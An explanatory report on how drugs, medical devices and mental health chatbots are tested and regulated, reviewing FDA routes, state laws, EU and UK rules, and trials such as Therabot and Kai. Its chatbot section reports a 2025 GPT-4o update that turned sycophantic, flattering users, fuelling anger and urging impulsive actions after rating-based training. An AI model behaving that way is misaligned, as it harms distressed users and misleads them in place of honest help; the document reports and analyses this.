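# Clinical trials before release for mental health chatbots, and the evidence a conversational AI should have to show

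## How are drugs and devices tested before release, and how are chatbots released now?

A clinical trial is a study in which researchers give people a product under set conditions and record what happens to their health. In the United States, a company must run such trials before it can sell a new drug, and often before it can sell a high-risk medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency responsible for both, reviews the results and decides whether to allow the sale. By contrast, companies that make chatbots, or conversational AI systems, usually test them in-house, publish some of the results and release them. People then talk to the chatbots about anything, including grief, panic and thoughts of suicide. In November 2025, the FDA asked a committee of outside advisers what evidence there should be for an "AI therapist" before and after it goes on sale.

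Chatbots fall into three kinds for this purpose. A general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, can be used for any task, including emotional support. A wellbeing chatbot is offered for stress, mood or companionship, and its maker doesn't claim that it treats a disorder. A therapeutic chatbot is one whose maker does claim that it treats or diagnoses a disorder. Two products built on the same software can be classed differently, one as a wellbeing chatbot and the other as a therapeutic one, because the maker's claims largely determine a product's intended use, which largely determines whether US law counts it as a medical device. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), its briefing for the advisers' meeting, FDA counted more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices that it had authorised, none of them for mental health. A year later it had still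 authorised no chatbot for mental health care.

Most of the use therefore lies outside the device system. The FDA estimates that there are tens of thousands of apps for monitoring or supporting mental health, most of them consumer wellness products that it has never reviewed. The need for support is large. According to the same briefing, 57.8 million American adults have a mental illness, and many go without consistent treatment. It is harder to estimate how much of the traffic on general-purpose chatbots is emotional. OpenAI remarked in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier, but it gave no number.

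### Drugs

Until 1938, an American company could sell a medicine without first showing the government that it was safe. In 1937, a Tennessee firm began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a new antibacterial drug that would appeal to children. The firm had not tested it, and the solvent was a highly toxic chemical related to antifreeze. Over 100 people died, many of them children, according to *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's own history. The next year, Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required manufacturers to prove to the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it.

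Until 1962, drug manufacturers in the United States had to show that a drug was safe but not that it worked. Thalidomide, a sedative that the FDA had not approved, had caused severe deformities in thousands of newborns abroad. According to the FDA's *Part III*, the country's narrow escape led Congress to pass the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required manufacturers to prove efficacy, gave the FDA stricter control over trials, and required researchers to obtain informed consent from the patients in them.

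Drug development begins with laboratory and animal studies. Before the first human dose, the company sends the FDA its animal and toxicity data, manufacturing details and study plan, and the agency has 30 days to respond. It can impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops the trial, if volunteers would face an unreasonable risk, the investigators are unqualified, or the materials for volunteers are misleading. Holds are rare. Testing in people then usually runs through four phases. The figures here come from *Step 3*, the FDA's public guide to clinical research.

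| Phase | Participants | Usual length | What researchers want to learn | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Which doses people tolerate, and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred, with the condition | Several months to 2 years | Further side effects, and early signs of efficacy | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000, with the condition | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug benefits a specific population, and its longer-term or rarer side effects | 25 to 30% |
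| 4 | Several thousand, with the condition | After approval | Safety once the drug is on sale | |

Researchers use phase 1 results to set the doses for phase 2. Phase 2 trials are too small to settle whether patients benefit, and researchers use them largely to gather more safety data and decide what phase 3 should measure. Phase 3 provides the main test of benefit and most of the safety data. Multiplying the three shares in the table shows that only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get past phase 3. A drug can drop out at any point because it proves too toxic, because it does too little, or because its owner no longer thinks it is worth the money.

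The FDA recently changed how much phase 3 evidence it normally requires for drugs. For decades its default was two adequate and well-controlled trials, although since 1997 the law has let it accept one such trial with supporting evidence. In February 2026, two of the agency's top officials announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would normally be enough. That evidence might be a known biological mechanism or results from other drugs of the same class. Former FDA officials had misgivings about how the agency had developed and announced the policy, as Al-Faruque reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026). Revised draft guidance followed in June, and the law firm Arnold & Porter reads it as widening the circumstances in which a single trial is enough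 (*FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026). Holding chatbots to "the drug standard" would therefore now normally mean requiring one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence.

### The parts of a trial

Suppose a company wants to show that its chatbot eases depression. It recruits 200 adults with moderate symptoms, and a computer randomly assigns each one to the chatbot or to a plain mood-diary app. This step is called randomisation, and it makes the study a randomised controlled trial. Because chance alone decides who gets which app, the two groups should be alike on average in severity, age, income and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would explain, the researchers can credit the difference to the chatbot.

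The diary app is the comparator, which is what the other group receives. The endpoint is the outcome the researchers agreed in advance to judge the trial by. Here it might be the score after eight weeks on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale that runs from 0 to 27 and whose last question asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. Say both groups start at an average of 15, the chatbot group falls to 9 and the diary group falls to 11. The trial supports crediting the chatbot with only two points of improvement, because the diary group improved by four without it, though the company could truthfully advertise a six-point improvement. The diary group may have improved because depression often lifts by itself, people tend to enrol when they feel at their worst, and being in a study can be comforting. The FDA notes that trials in behavioural health typically randomise participants because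 placebo responses in the field are high.

Blinding means keeping participants, staff or assessors from knowing who received which product, so that their hopes do not bias the results. This is easy with a pill but harder with software, for which the FDA wants a sham or rival program that matches the real one in everything except the therapeutic element, including the time people spend on it. An adverse event is any harmful occurrence during use, whether or not the product caused it. If someone in the diary group takes an overdose, the researchers record it just as they would in the chatbot group. Comparing the groups then gives some indication of whether the chatbot adds to the risk.

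FDA's *PMA Clinical Studies*, a guide for makers of high-risk devices, recognises four comparators: no treatment, a placebo, an existing effective treatment, and historical records of similar patients. It also requires a well-controlled study to use a test device that is standardised in its composition or design and in its performance. This condition is harder to meet with a chatbot than with a pill or a pacemaker, because a chatbot composes a new reply each time and its maker may revise it during the study.

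### Devices

If the FDA ever authorises a therapeutic chatbot, it will do so as a device, and devices do not go through the phases of drug trials. The law sorts devices by risk into three classes. *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (Sarata, 2023) gives an elastic bandage as an example of Class I, a stethoscope of Class II and a silicone breast implant of Class III. All three classes have general requirements, such as registering the product and reporting adverse events. Class II devices may also be subject to special controls, such as requirements for particular clinical data or label warnings.

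Devices that the FDA reviews before sale can reach the market by three routes. Premarket approval is for high-risk devices, and the maker must show that the device is safe and effective using evidence from the device itself. The 510(k) route, named after a section of the law, is for devices of low to moderate risk. The maker must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. De Novo is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification* explains that such a device would otherwise be placed in Class III automatically, whatever its risk. If the FDA grants a De Novo request, it puts the device in Class I or II, and later products can cite that device as their predicate. The first therapeutic chatbot to be granted De Novo would therefore help set the requirements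 for later ones.

Many devices reach the market without a randomised trial because most are exempt from premarket review. The Institute of Medicine's *The 510(k) Clearance Process* (2011) gives a federal estimate for 2003 to 2007: 67% of devices were exempt, 31% came through 510(k) and 1% through premarket approval. A 510(k) reviewer asks whether a device is equivalent to an earlier one, called its predicate, and the maker can often show this with laboratory tests. The Institute's committee criticised this route because the predicate's own safety and effectiveness may never have been examined, and the chain of predicates can run back to products that were on the market in 1976. For high-risk devices, the FDA expects proof of effectiveness to consist principally of well-controlled investigations, but its definition of valid scientific evidence also includes studies without matched controls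 and well-documented case histories.

The FDA defends the 510(k) process in *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, arguing that needless review would keep useful devices from patients and draw its staff away from the risky ones. It also points out that fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices a year are subject to a recall in either of the two more serious categories. That is a fair answer to the charge that the process lets through dangerous devices, but a low recall rate is little evidence of benefit, since a device that does nothing may never be recalled.

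Few of the AI devices on the US market appear to have been tested on patient outcomes. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They could link 34 of the 1,357 to a registered trial, and three to a trial whose main endpoint was a patient outcome, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. The count may be somewhat low, because the researchers found trials mainly through registry links in the FDA's public summaries and would have missed a trial that no summary mentioned. Also, 78% of the devices are for radiology, where a developer can check a program's reading of a scan against a known diagnosis without following any patient. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* describes a separate review of 903 AI devices that also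 found little clinical testing. In that review, 24% of the devices had no clinical performance study, and only 2% of the investigations were randomised trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues blame financial incentives as well as the law. Investors reward a start-up for clearance, and insurers pay for cleared devices with or without evidence on outcomes, so a long trial costs a company a great deal and brings little immediate return.

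Mental health software has faced a stricter test than the average device. By November 2025 the FDA had authorised fewer than twenty digital devices for mental health, none of which used AI. They are typically available only on prescription, each for a specific condition such as insomnia or opioid use disorder, and the FDA describes randomised trials as the usual study design in the field. A chatbot maker who wanted to claim a treatment effect would probably have to meet that expectation, even if makers of radiology software do not.

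### Chatbots

OpenAI has described how it prepares a model for release. It starts from a base model, a program that has already learned from a very large body of text, and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. How a chatbot responds to a distressed person depends largely on how the company weighs these signals against each other.

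A finished candidate then goes through several checks, which OpenAI described in May 2025. Staff run it on fixed sets of test questions, and experts inside the company talk to it in what they call "vibe checks". Safety tests include questions about suicide and health, and OpenAI does not release a candidate that fails to meet its safety bar. For its most advanced models, OpenAI also has people inside and outside the company try to provoke harmful behaviour (red teaming). The last check is an A/B test, in which a small number of real users get the new version while others keep the old one.

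An A/B test resembles a randomised trial because companies normally assign users to versions by chance and use the old version as the comparator. OpenAI's tests differ from a trial mainly in their endpoint. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and patterns of use. These do not measure whether a user is less depressed a month later, and a reply can please someone while harming them.

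In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Among other changes, the update added users' ratings as a reward signal. It had done well on fixed tests, and users in the A/B test liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and relied on the test results. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company called the launch "the wrong call" and acknowledged risks to mental health.

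A defective drug would have taken far longer than four days to withdraw, and the speed of the repair is a real advantage of software. But the update went from a small test group to the general public in two days, before anyone had looked at its effects on users over time. OpenAI promised afterwards to treat personality problems and similar faults as reasons to block a launch, even when the ratings look good. It later added emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests before release, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*.

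When a company releases a major model, it also publishes a system card, which describes the tests and their results. The self-harm tests in OpenAI's recent *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use long, ambiguous conversations in which the user's intent isn't clear from any single message, and the score depends on whether the model notices the signs and responds safely. Separate tests for users under 18 cover six areas, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance, and Astra did better than its predecessor in all six. OpenAI warns that the cases are deliberately hard and that the scores don't show how often failures occur in ordinary use. The tests also grade only the model's replies, without following the people who receive them as a clinical trial would.

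A system card can also change after the product is released. OpenAI published this one on 3 September 2026 and amended it on three dates that month. One amendment corrected scores on a benchmark of health questions after OpenAI found that it had configured the test wrongly. OpenAI keeps a public log of these edits, which is good practice, but the published health scores were wrong when people began using Astra on the first day.

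OpenAI keeps measuring its models after release. The *GPT-5.1 System Card* distinguishes offline evaluations, which resemble a worst case and often include earlier bad replies to see whether the model will follow them, from online measurements, which estimate how common a problem is among actual users. The online measurements are closer to what a drug regulator would call safety data, but they too describe conversations and don't show what happened to the user afterward.

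Chatbots also keep changing after release. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year or so. At that pace, a phase 3 trial lasting one to four years would span about five to twenty versions. The differences between versions can be large. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares two versions of one model, dated 15 August and 3 October, on difficult conversations. The score rose from 0.273 to 0.926 on the mental health test, where 1 is perfect, and from 0.507 to 0.976 on the emotional reliance test. The tests were new and deliberately hard, but someone who turned to the chatbot in a crisis in August and again in October still used two quite different products under the same name.

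Many makers of wellbeing and therapeutic chatbots build on a general-purpose model that another company controls. The FDA notes that such a model may not itself be a medical device and that its developers intend it to change rapidly. Unless a maker has arranged to keep the version it tested, an update by its supplier could leave it selling a different product from the one in its trial, however careful that trial was.

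## Which mental health chatbots does the law require to show evidence?

In the United States, a chatbot's maker must show the FDA evidence before release only if it intends the chatbot to diagnose, treat or prevent a disorder. Even then, the agency waives the rules for some low-risk products. The *Science & Tech Spotlight* from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports that no company had completed that process with a chatbot for mental health care by November 2026. GAO also reported that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025.

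### How US law sorts a chatbot

The law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease or other condition, or to affect the structure or function of the body by non-chemical means. Software can meet either test. A program that slows a user's breathing arguably affects a bodily function, so the second test could have covered many relaxation apps if Congress had not written an exception for them.

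Much therefore depends on intended use, which the FDA judges by what its regulations call objective intent. The FDA told its advisers in November 2025 that evidence of intent can come from what a company says about its product, how the product is designed, or how the company distributes it. A disclaimer alone does not determine intended use. In July 2025 the agency sent a warning letter to Whoop, whose wristband estimated users' blood pressure. Whoop called this a wellness feature, but the FDA answered that estimating blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure. The FDA could in principle apply the same reasoning to a "wellness" chatbot that takes users who say they are depressed through a full course of cognitive behavioural therapy. But a company's claims are much easier to police than its product's design, and the agency has since become more lenient. The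 law firm Foley & Lardner, which compares two guidance documents of January 2026 with their earlier versions in *Digital Health Policy* (2026), reads them as a deliberate relaxation for wearables and other low-risk products.

Congress wrote the exception for lifestyle software in December 2016. Under the provision, which FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) quotes, software is not a device if its maker intends it to maintain or encourage a healthy lifestyle and it is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease. The exception applies regardless of risk. For some other kinds of software the law excludes, including certain programs that help doctors make decisions, the FDA can bring a product back under the device rules if it finds that the product is reasonably likely to cause serious harm. Congress gave it no such power over healthy-lifestyle software. To regulate a dangerous wellness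 chatbot as a device, the FDA would have to argue that the chatbot was related to a disease, because the danger alone would not be enough.

In its wellness guidance, the FDA explains how it applies the exception and takes a similarly lenient approach to low-risk gadgets. A product qualifies if it poses little safety risk and its maker makes only general wellness claims for it. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) lists promoting relaxation and managing stress among the permitted claims. Moen (2026) notes in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* that a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder disqualifies a product, and that the revised guidance never mentions AI. Moen's tracker appears on the website of Veisund, which sells a mental health app.

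Those two claims are harder to tell apart than they seem, because the guidance also permits a second category of claims, about how a healthy lifestyle helps reduce the risk or impact of certain chronic conditions. The 2019 edition gave the example of software that tracks sleep, work and exercise and "may help living well with anxiety". Someone with an anxiety disorder who is browsing an app store would probably not notice the difference between an app that helps people live well with anxiety and one that treats it. That edition's examples of risky technology were also physical, such as implants and lasers, whereas the main danger from a chatbot is what it writes.

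Some software meets the definition of a device and still escapes the rules, because the FDA has announced that it does not intend to enforce them. One of its examples is an app that gives people with a diagnosed psychiatric condition a "skill of the day" to use when their anxiety rises. Another sends reminders and encouragement to people recovering from addiction. Both are for people with a diagnosis, so neither could pass as a wellness product, but the FDA considers them low-risk. Its attention is on apps that provide therapy for specific psychiatric disorders, according to Sidley's *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* (2025), a law firm's account of the advisers' meeting. A chatbot maker might try to present its product as a source of daily skills. The comparison would be weak, since an app with a fixed list of techniques cannot improvise an answer to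 a user who mentions suicide. (A pilot programme called TEMPO offers a further, conditional form of leniency for some devices that patients use under a clinician's supervision.)

### One model sold in three ways

Suppose a company sells one language model as three apps with different names. The first is sold "to help you unwind". Relaxation is a permitted wellness claim, so the company can release this app without showing the FDA anything.

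The second app is for treating depression, which makes it a device. The nearest existing category is the computerised behavioural therapy device, which the FDA created for an addiction app in 2017. Its regulation requires clinical data showing that the therapy works when the software delivers it, and covers only prescription products that support a clinician's treatment of a particular condition. A chatbot that anyone could download and use alone would not fit, so its maker would probably need a De Novo request or premarket approval. The maker would also have to decide which conditions it claims to treat, because people with depression will also talk to a chatbot about their drinking, their panic attacks and their marriage.

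The third product is a general assistant that the company advertises for writing, coding and everyday questions. Its maker claims no health purpose, so on the usual reading it is not a device, even if many people confide in it. Training and testing a model on conversations about suicide, as companies such as OpenAI do, should not make the assistant a device. One could argue that design is evidence of intent, but if a safety measure counted as proof of an intention to treat, companies could avoid regulation by making their assistants less careful.

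A depressed person who typed the same message into all three chatbots might get the same reply, but only the company that promised to treat depression would have had to test how such replies affect people. The present rules therefore favor companies that make vague claims. A company that has good evidence and wants to say so has to pay for a trial and a review, while a competitor with no evidence can reach the same customers by promising to help them feel calm.

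Advertising law closes part of this gap. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive marketing, requires companies to have competent and reliable scientific evidence for a health claim before they make it. Under its 2022 guidance, this generally means randomised controlled trials. The rule applies to wellness products too. In 2016 the maker of Lumosity, a set of brain-training games, paid $2 million to settle the commission's charge that it had advertised benefits it could not support. But the duty depends on what a company claims, so a company that advertised its chatbot as "clinically proven to reduce stress" would need a trial, while one that called it "a friend who is always there" probably would not. Companies also do not need the commission's permission before they start selling.

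People who say a chatbot has harmed them can also sue. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports on a plaintiff who alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment for his mental health. If courts accepted that theory, the maker of a general assistant could be liable for its answers even if it never offered the assistant as a treatment.

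### What the FDA has authorised

The digital mental health devices that the FDA has authorised work more like structured courses or games than conversations. According to the FDA's briefing, they treat or help to diagnose attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), substance use, insomnia, several forms of depression, anxiety, autism and eating disorders. According to Moen, the FDA also cleared Motivista on 30 July 2026 for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation, alongside a clinician's care.

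Three of these products give an idea of the evidence that the agency has accepted.

- **reSET (2017)** delivers lessons in behavioural therapy to people with substance use disorders. In a 12-week trial of 399 patients, 40.3% of those who used it alongside standard treatment stayed abstinent, against 17.6% of those who had standard treatment alone. The patients knew which group they were in.
- **EndeavorRx (2020)** is a video game for children with ADHD. Its main trial randomly assigned 348 children to the game or to a word game for four weeks. Children who played EndeavorRx improved more on a computerised test of attention, but their parents' ratings of their symptoms improved about equally in both groups.
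- **Rejoyn (2024)** combines exercises in recognising emotional faces with short therapy lessons, for adults who already take an antidepressant. Its trial randomised 386 people to the app or to a sham version for six weeks. Depression scores fell by about two points more with the real app on a 60-point scale, and in the main planned analysis that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

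So the FDA has required randomised trials of these products without insisting on large or unambiguous benefits. The agency's slides for its advisers (FDA, 2025) cite the decisions on reSET and EndeavorRx beside a list of what a trial needs, including a reasonable control group and an appropriate length. A chatbot maker could fairly ask to be held to the same standard of benefit. The maker would find it harder to rely on these products' safety record, because staff can read every lesson in a fixed course before a patient sees it but can't review all of a chatbot's replies in advance.

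Two companies advertise that their mental health chatbots have an FDA designation that allows faster review, according to GAO. The designation applies to narrow medical uses and does not guarantee authorisation. GAO adds that some companies report completed or ongoing randomised trials, and that experts want more high-quality studies.

Companies planning such trials still lack the guidance that would help them most, the FDA's "Clinical Evidence Considerations for Digital Mental Health Treatment Devices". The agency has intended to publish it for years. McDermott Will & Emery's *CDRH Looks Ahead With FY 2025 Proposed Guidance Agenda* records it on the agency's "under construction" list for fiscal 2025, and the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts it on the same list a year later. That list ranks below the agency's two priority lists. Moen found no sign of even a draft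 by September 2026.

The FDA's newest agenda, published on 1 October 2026, has only one draft guidance among its top priorities, and it concerns generative AI, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The draft would follow the discussion paper on generative AI devices that the FDA issued in August, and it could be more useful to chatbot makers than the mental health document. But guidance only describes how companies can meet a duty they already have, so it would not bring a wellness chatbot or a general assistant under the device rules.

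### State laws

States have acted faster than the federal government, using their powers to license professionals and protect consumers. Five laws that took effect between May 2025 and January 2026 show the main approaches.

| State | In effect | What the law demands | Evidence before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | A mental health chatbot must disclose that it is AI. Its supplier may not sell users' identifiable health information and faces limits on advertising in the chat. | Testing is one condition of an optional legal defence |
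| Nevada | July 2025 | Companies may not present an AI system as able to provide professional mental health care, or offer one programmed to do so. | None |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Only a licensed professional may provide therapy. Professionals may use AI for support tasks but may not let it conduct therapy with clients. | None would be enough |
| New York | November 2025 | An AI companion must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and must remind users regularly that it is not human. | None |
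| California (SB 243) | January 2026 | A companion chatbot must have a published protocol on suicide and self-harm, with extra protection for minors. Operators must report yearly on crisis referrals from July 2027. | None |

None of the five requires a clinical trial before release. Utah comes closest. A supplier there can gain a defence against some legal claims by filing a written policy with the state and following it. Among other things, the policy must provide for testing, before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist would. Taken literally, this is a demanding standard, because the testing would have to compare the harm from using the chatbot with the harm from seeing a human therapist. But the testing need not be a clinical trial, and a supplier that does not want the defence can skip it.

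Illinois, by contrast, bans chatbots from providing therapy without a professional in charge, whatever the evidence for them. Even if an excellent trial showed that a company's chatbot relieved depression as well as a therapist does, the company could not offer it as therapy in the state without that supervision. Whether FDA authorisation would change that is unsettled, though the company would probably argue in court that federal device law overrides the state's. The Illinois law exempts self-help materials that do not purport to be therapy, so there too a company can face fewer restrictions by claiming less for its product.

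The laws in New York and California have an advantage over the federal definition because they cover a wider range of products. They apply to chatbots that can act as companions, whether or not the maker claims to treat anything. But their requirements are much lighter. A company can publish and follow a crisis protocol without knowing whether it prevents any deaths. California's yearly reports will count the referrals that chatbots make to crisis services, but they will not show what happened to the people referred.

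Legislators across the country introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026). Washington and Oregon, for instance, passed companion chatbot laws similar to California's, requiring disclosure, crisis protocols and safeguards for minors. Moen's *red flags in a mental-health chatbot* (2026), a checklist for users drawn partly from state statutes, warns against chatbots that call themselves therapists, hide that they are AI or sell what people type.

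It is uncertain how long the state laws will last. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that seeks a single national AI policy to replace differing state laws. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory notes in *Paranoid Android* that such an order cannot repeal a statute. Clinicians' groups also want national rules, and in comments to the FDA they asked it to take the lead so that people's protection does not depend on where they live.

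### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Whether European device law applies also depends first on the maker's stated purpose. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers software for diagnosing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease, and its preamble excludes software for general purposes and for "life-style and well-being". The unwinding app and the general assistant would therefore fall outside the regulation, much as they fall outside device requirements in the United States.

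A therapeutic chatbot would need a CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. Its maker must write a clinical evaluation, a reasoned review of the evidence that the device is safe and performs as claimed. Every class of device needs this evaluation, but it can draw on published studies and data from similar devices. The regulation normally requires new clinical investigations only for implants and the highest-risk class. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually falls in class IIa or above, where an independent organisation called a notified body must check the maker's work. Some therapy apps have gone on sale in class I, where the maker largely certifies itself.

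Germany uses insurance payments to give makers a stronger incentive to run trials that device law often doesn't require. Since 2020, its public health insurers have covered digital health apps that the federal medicines agency lists, and a permanent listing requires a comparative study showing a benefit to patients. An app with promising early data can have a provisional listing, normally for a year, while its maker finishes the study. Makers can still sell an unlisted app, so the study is required for reimbursement but not for release.

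The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly builds on this classification. An AI system that is a medical device counts as high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it, and its maker must then meet duties such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. Makers of wellbeing and general-purpose chatbots have lighter obligations. They must make sure users know they are talking to a machine, and the Act bans systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. None of these duties includes a trial of how a chatbot affects its users' mental health.

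In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance on digital mental health technology in February 2025. Under this guidance, a product counts as a medical device if it has a medical purpose and its software is complex enough. A digital leaflet about depression would not be complex enough, but a program that tailors therapy to each user probably would be. In 2023, the agency had said that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims, but that a model adapted or directed to a medical purpose is likely to be one.

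At least one chatbot, Limbic Access, has qualified under the British rules. It collects information from people referring themselves to the National Health Service's talking therapies, and it received class IIa certification in January 2023. It helps a service assess new patients but does not treat them, so it is not a precedent for an AI therapist. Its certification does show that a regulator can classify and certify a conversational product with a narrow purpose. Much other medical software in Britain remains in class I, where the maker declares its own compliance. The government has long planned to move some of it into higher classes.

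### Bills in Congress

The federal bills that deal most directly with companion chatbots would restrict who can use them. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and would require age checks and regular reminders that the chatbot is not human. It would give adults no new information about whether the chatbots are safe for them.

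The same two senators have also proposed testing the most advanced AI systems before release for dangers such as loss of human control and use by hostile states. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would stop developers from deploying these systems unless they took part in an evaluation programme run by the Department of Energy. The bill shows that some legislators will consider making release conditional on evidence, but it would not require anyone to measure depression or self-harm among users.

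In late October 2026, a senator released draft legislation that would give the FDA new authority to oversee AI, according to *This Week at FDA*, a bulletin from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The agency would probably need a change in the law like this before it could demand trials of wellbeing chatbots, because Congress removed healthy-lifestyle software from the definition of a device. The FDA could do more with its existing powers, for example by treating a chatbot that delivers therapy as a device whatever its maker calls it. It would be much harder to justify treating a general assistant as a device if its maker promises nothing about health.

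## What have randomised trials shown about benefit?

In randomised trials, several chatbots have eased depression more than no treatment did, mostly over a few weeks and in adults with mild or moderate symptoms. The results for anxiety are mixed. Recent trials comparing chatbots with a stronger alternative, such as a workbook, ordinary ChatGPT or group therapy, have found no clear extra benefit for depression. Most chatbots have never been tested in a good trial. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a finding by Hua and colleagues that only 16% of mental health chatbots built on large language models had been rigorously tested to see whether they work.

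Trials use different questionnaires, so researchers often convert their results to an effect size, which is the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. Many of the earlier trials tested rule-based chatbots, which pick from replies that their designers wrote in advance. Their results may not hold for generative chatbots, which compose new replies with a language model.

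### Therabot

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a generative chatbot that a Dartmouth College team built and trained on therapy dialogues selected by experts. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reports on 210 American adults recruited through adverts on Meta's platforms. They had symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these problems. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users to talk to it every day for four weeks, and they could then use it as they liked for another four.

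*GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a post on the research blog The Mental Elf, gives the score changes in both groups of the Therabot trial. Average scores on the PHQ-9, a 27-point depression scale, fell by 6.1 points in four weeks with Therabot and by 2.6 on the waiting list. By eight weeks they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2. The difference between the groups was about three and a half points both times. The effect size for anxiety was 0.84 at four weeks and 0.79 at eight, and for worries about weight it was 0.82 and then 0.63. These effects are moderate to large, but the groups were small and the estimates are imprecise. The eight-week effect on weight concerns could plausibly lie between 0.07 and 1.18.

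People often quote a larger figure for depression. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (Im and Woo, 2025), a review of 14 studies, lists Therabot's results as reductions of 51% in depression, 31% in anxiety and 19% in eating concerns. Those percentages describe the Therabot group alone. If a fall of 7.9 points was a 51% reduction, the group started at about 15.5, and a waiting-list group that started at the same level would have improved by about 27% without treatment. Im and Woo also put the effect size for depression at about 0.85. Dividing the four-week gap of 3.5 points by the spread of individual changes, about 6 points, gives 0.58. Different formulas can produce quite different effect sizes from the same data, so it helps to look at the difference in points as well.

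Of the participants who had access to the chatbot, 95% tried it. The average user sent 260 messages and spent a little over six hours with it in four weeks. Users rated their bond with the program about as highly as outpatients rate their bond with a therapist. Only seven of the 210 participants dropped out over the eight weeks.

Trained staff read every Therabot reply after it was sent and contacted the participant if the reply was inappropriate. In a group of 106 people, they stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user's suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot, for instance when it had given medical advice. The trial therefore tested the chatbot with a safety team, and a company that released the same software without one would be selling an untested product.

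Everyone in the trial also knew which group they were in, and they rated their own symptoms. The Mental Elf reports that about 27% of participants were also having other treatment. Randomisation should have spread those people fairly evenly between the groups, so that treatment is unlikely to explain the result. Expectation is a more serious concern, because only one group had received anything to feel hopeful about.

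### Comparisons with human help

A much larger trial, published in April 2026, tested Kai, a generative chatbot that works inside WhatsApp or iMessage and combines open conversation with exercises from several kinds of therapy. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to Kai, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. On the GAD-7, an anxiety scale from 0 to 21, Kai's users did about 2.2 points better than either other group. On the PHQ-9, a depression scale, they did two points better than the waiting list, but not reliably better than group therapy. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups.

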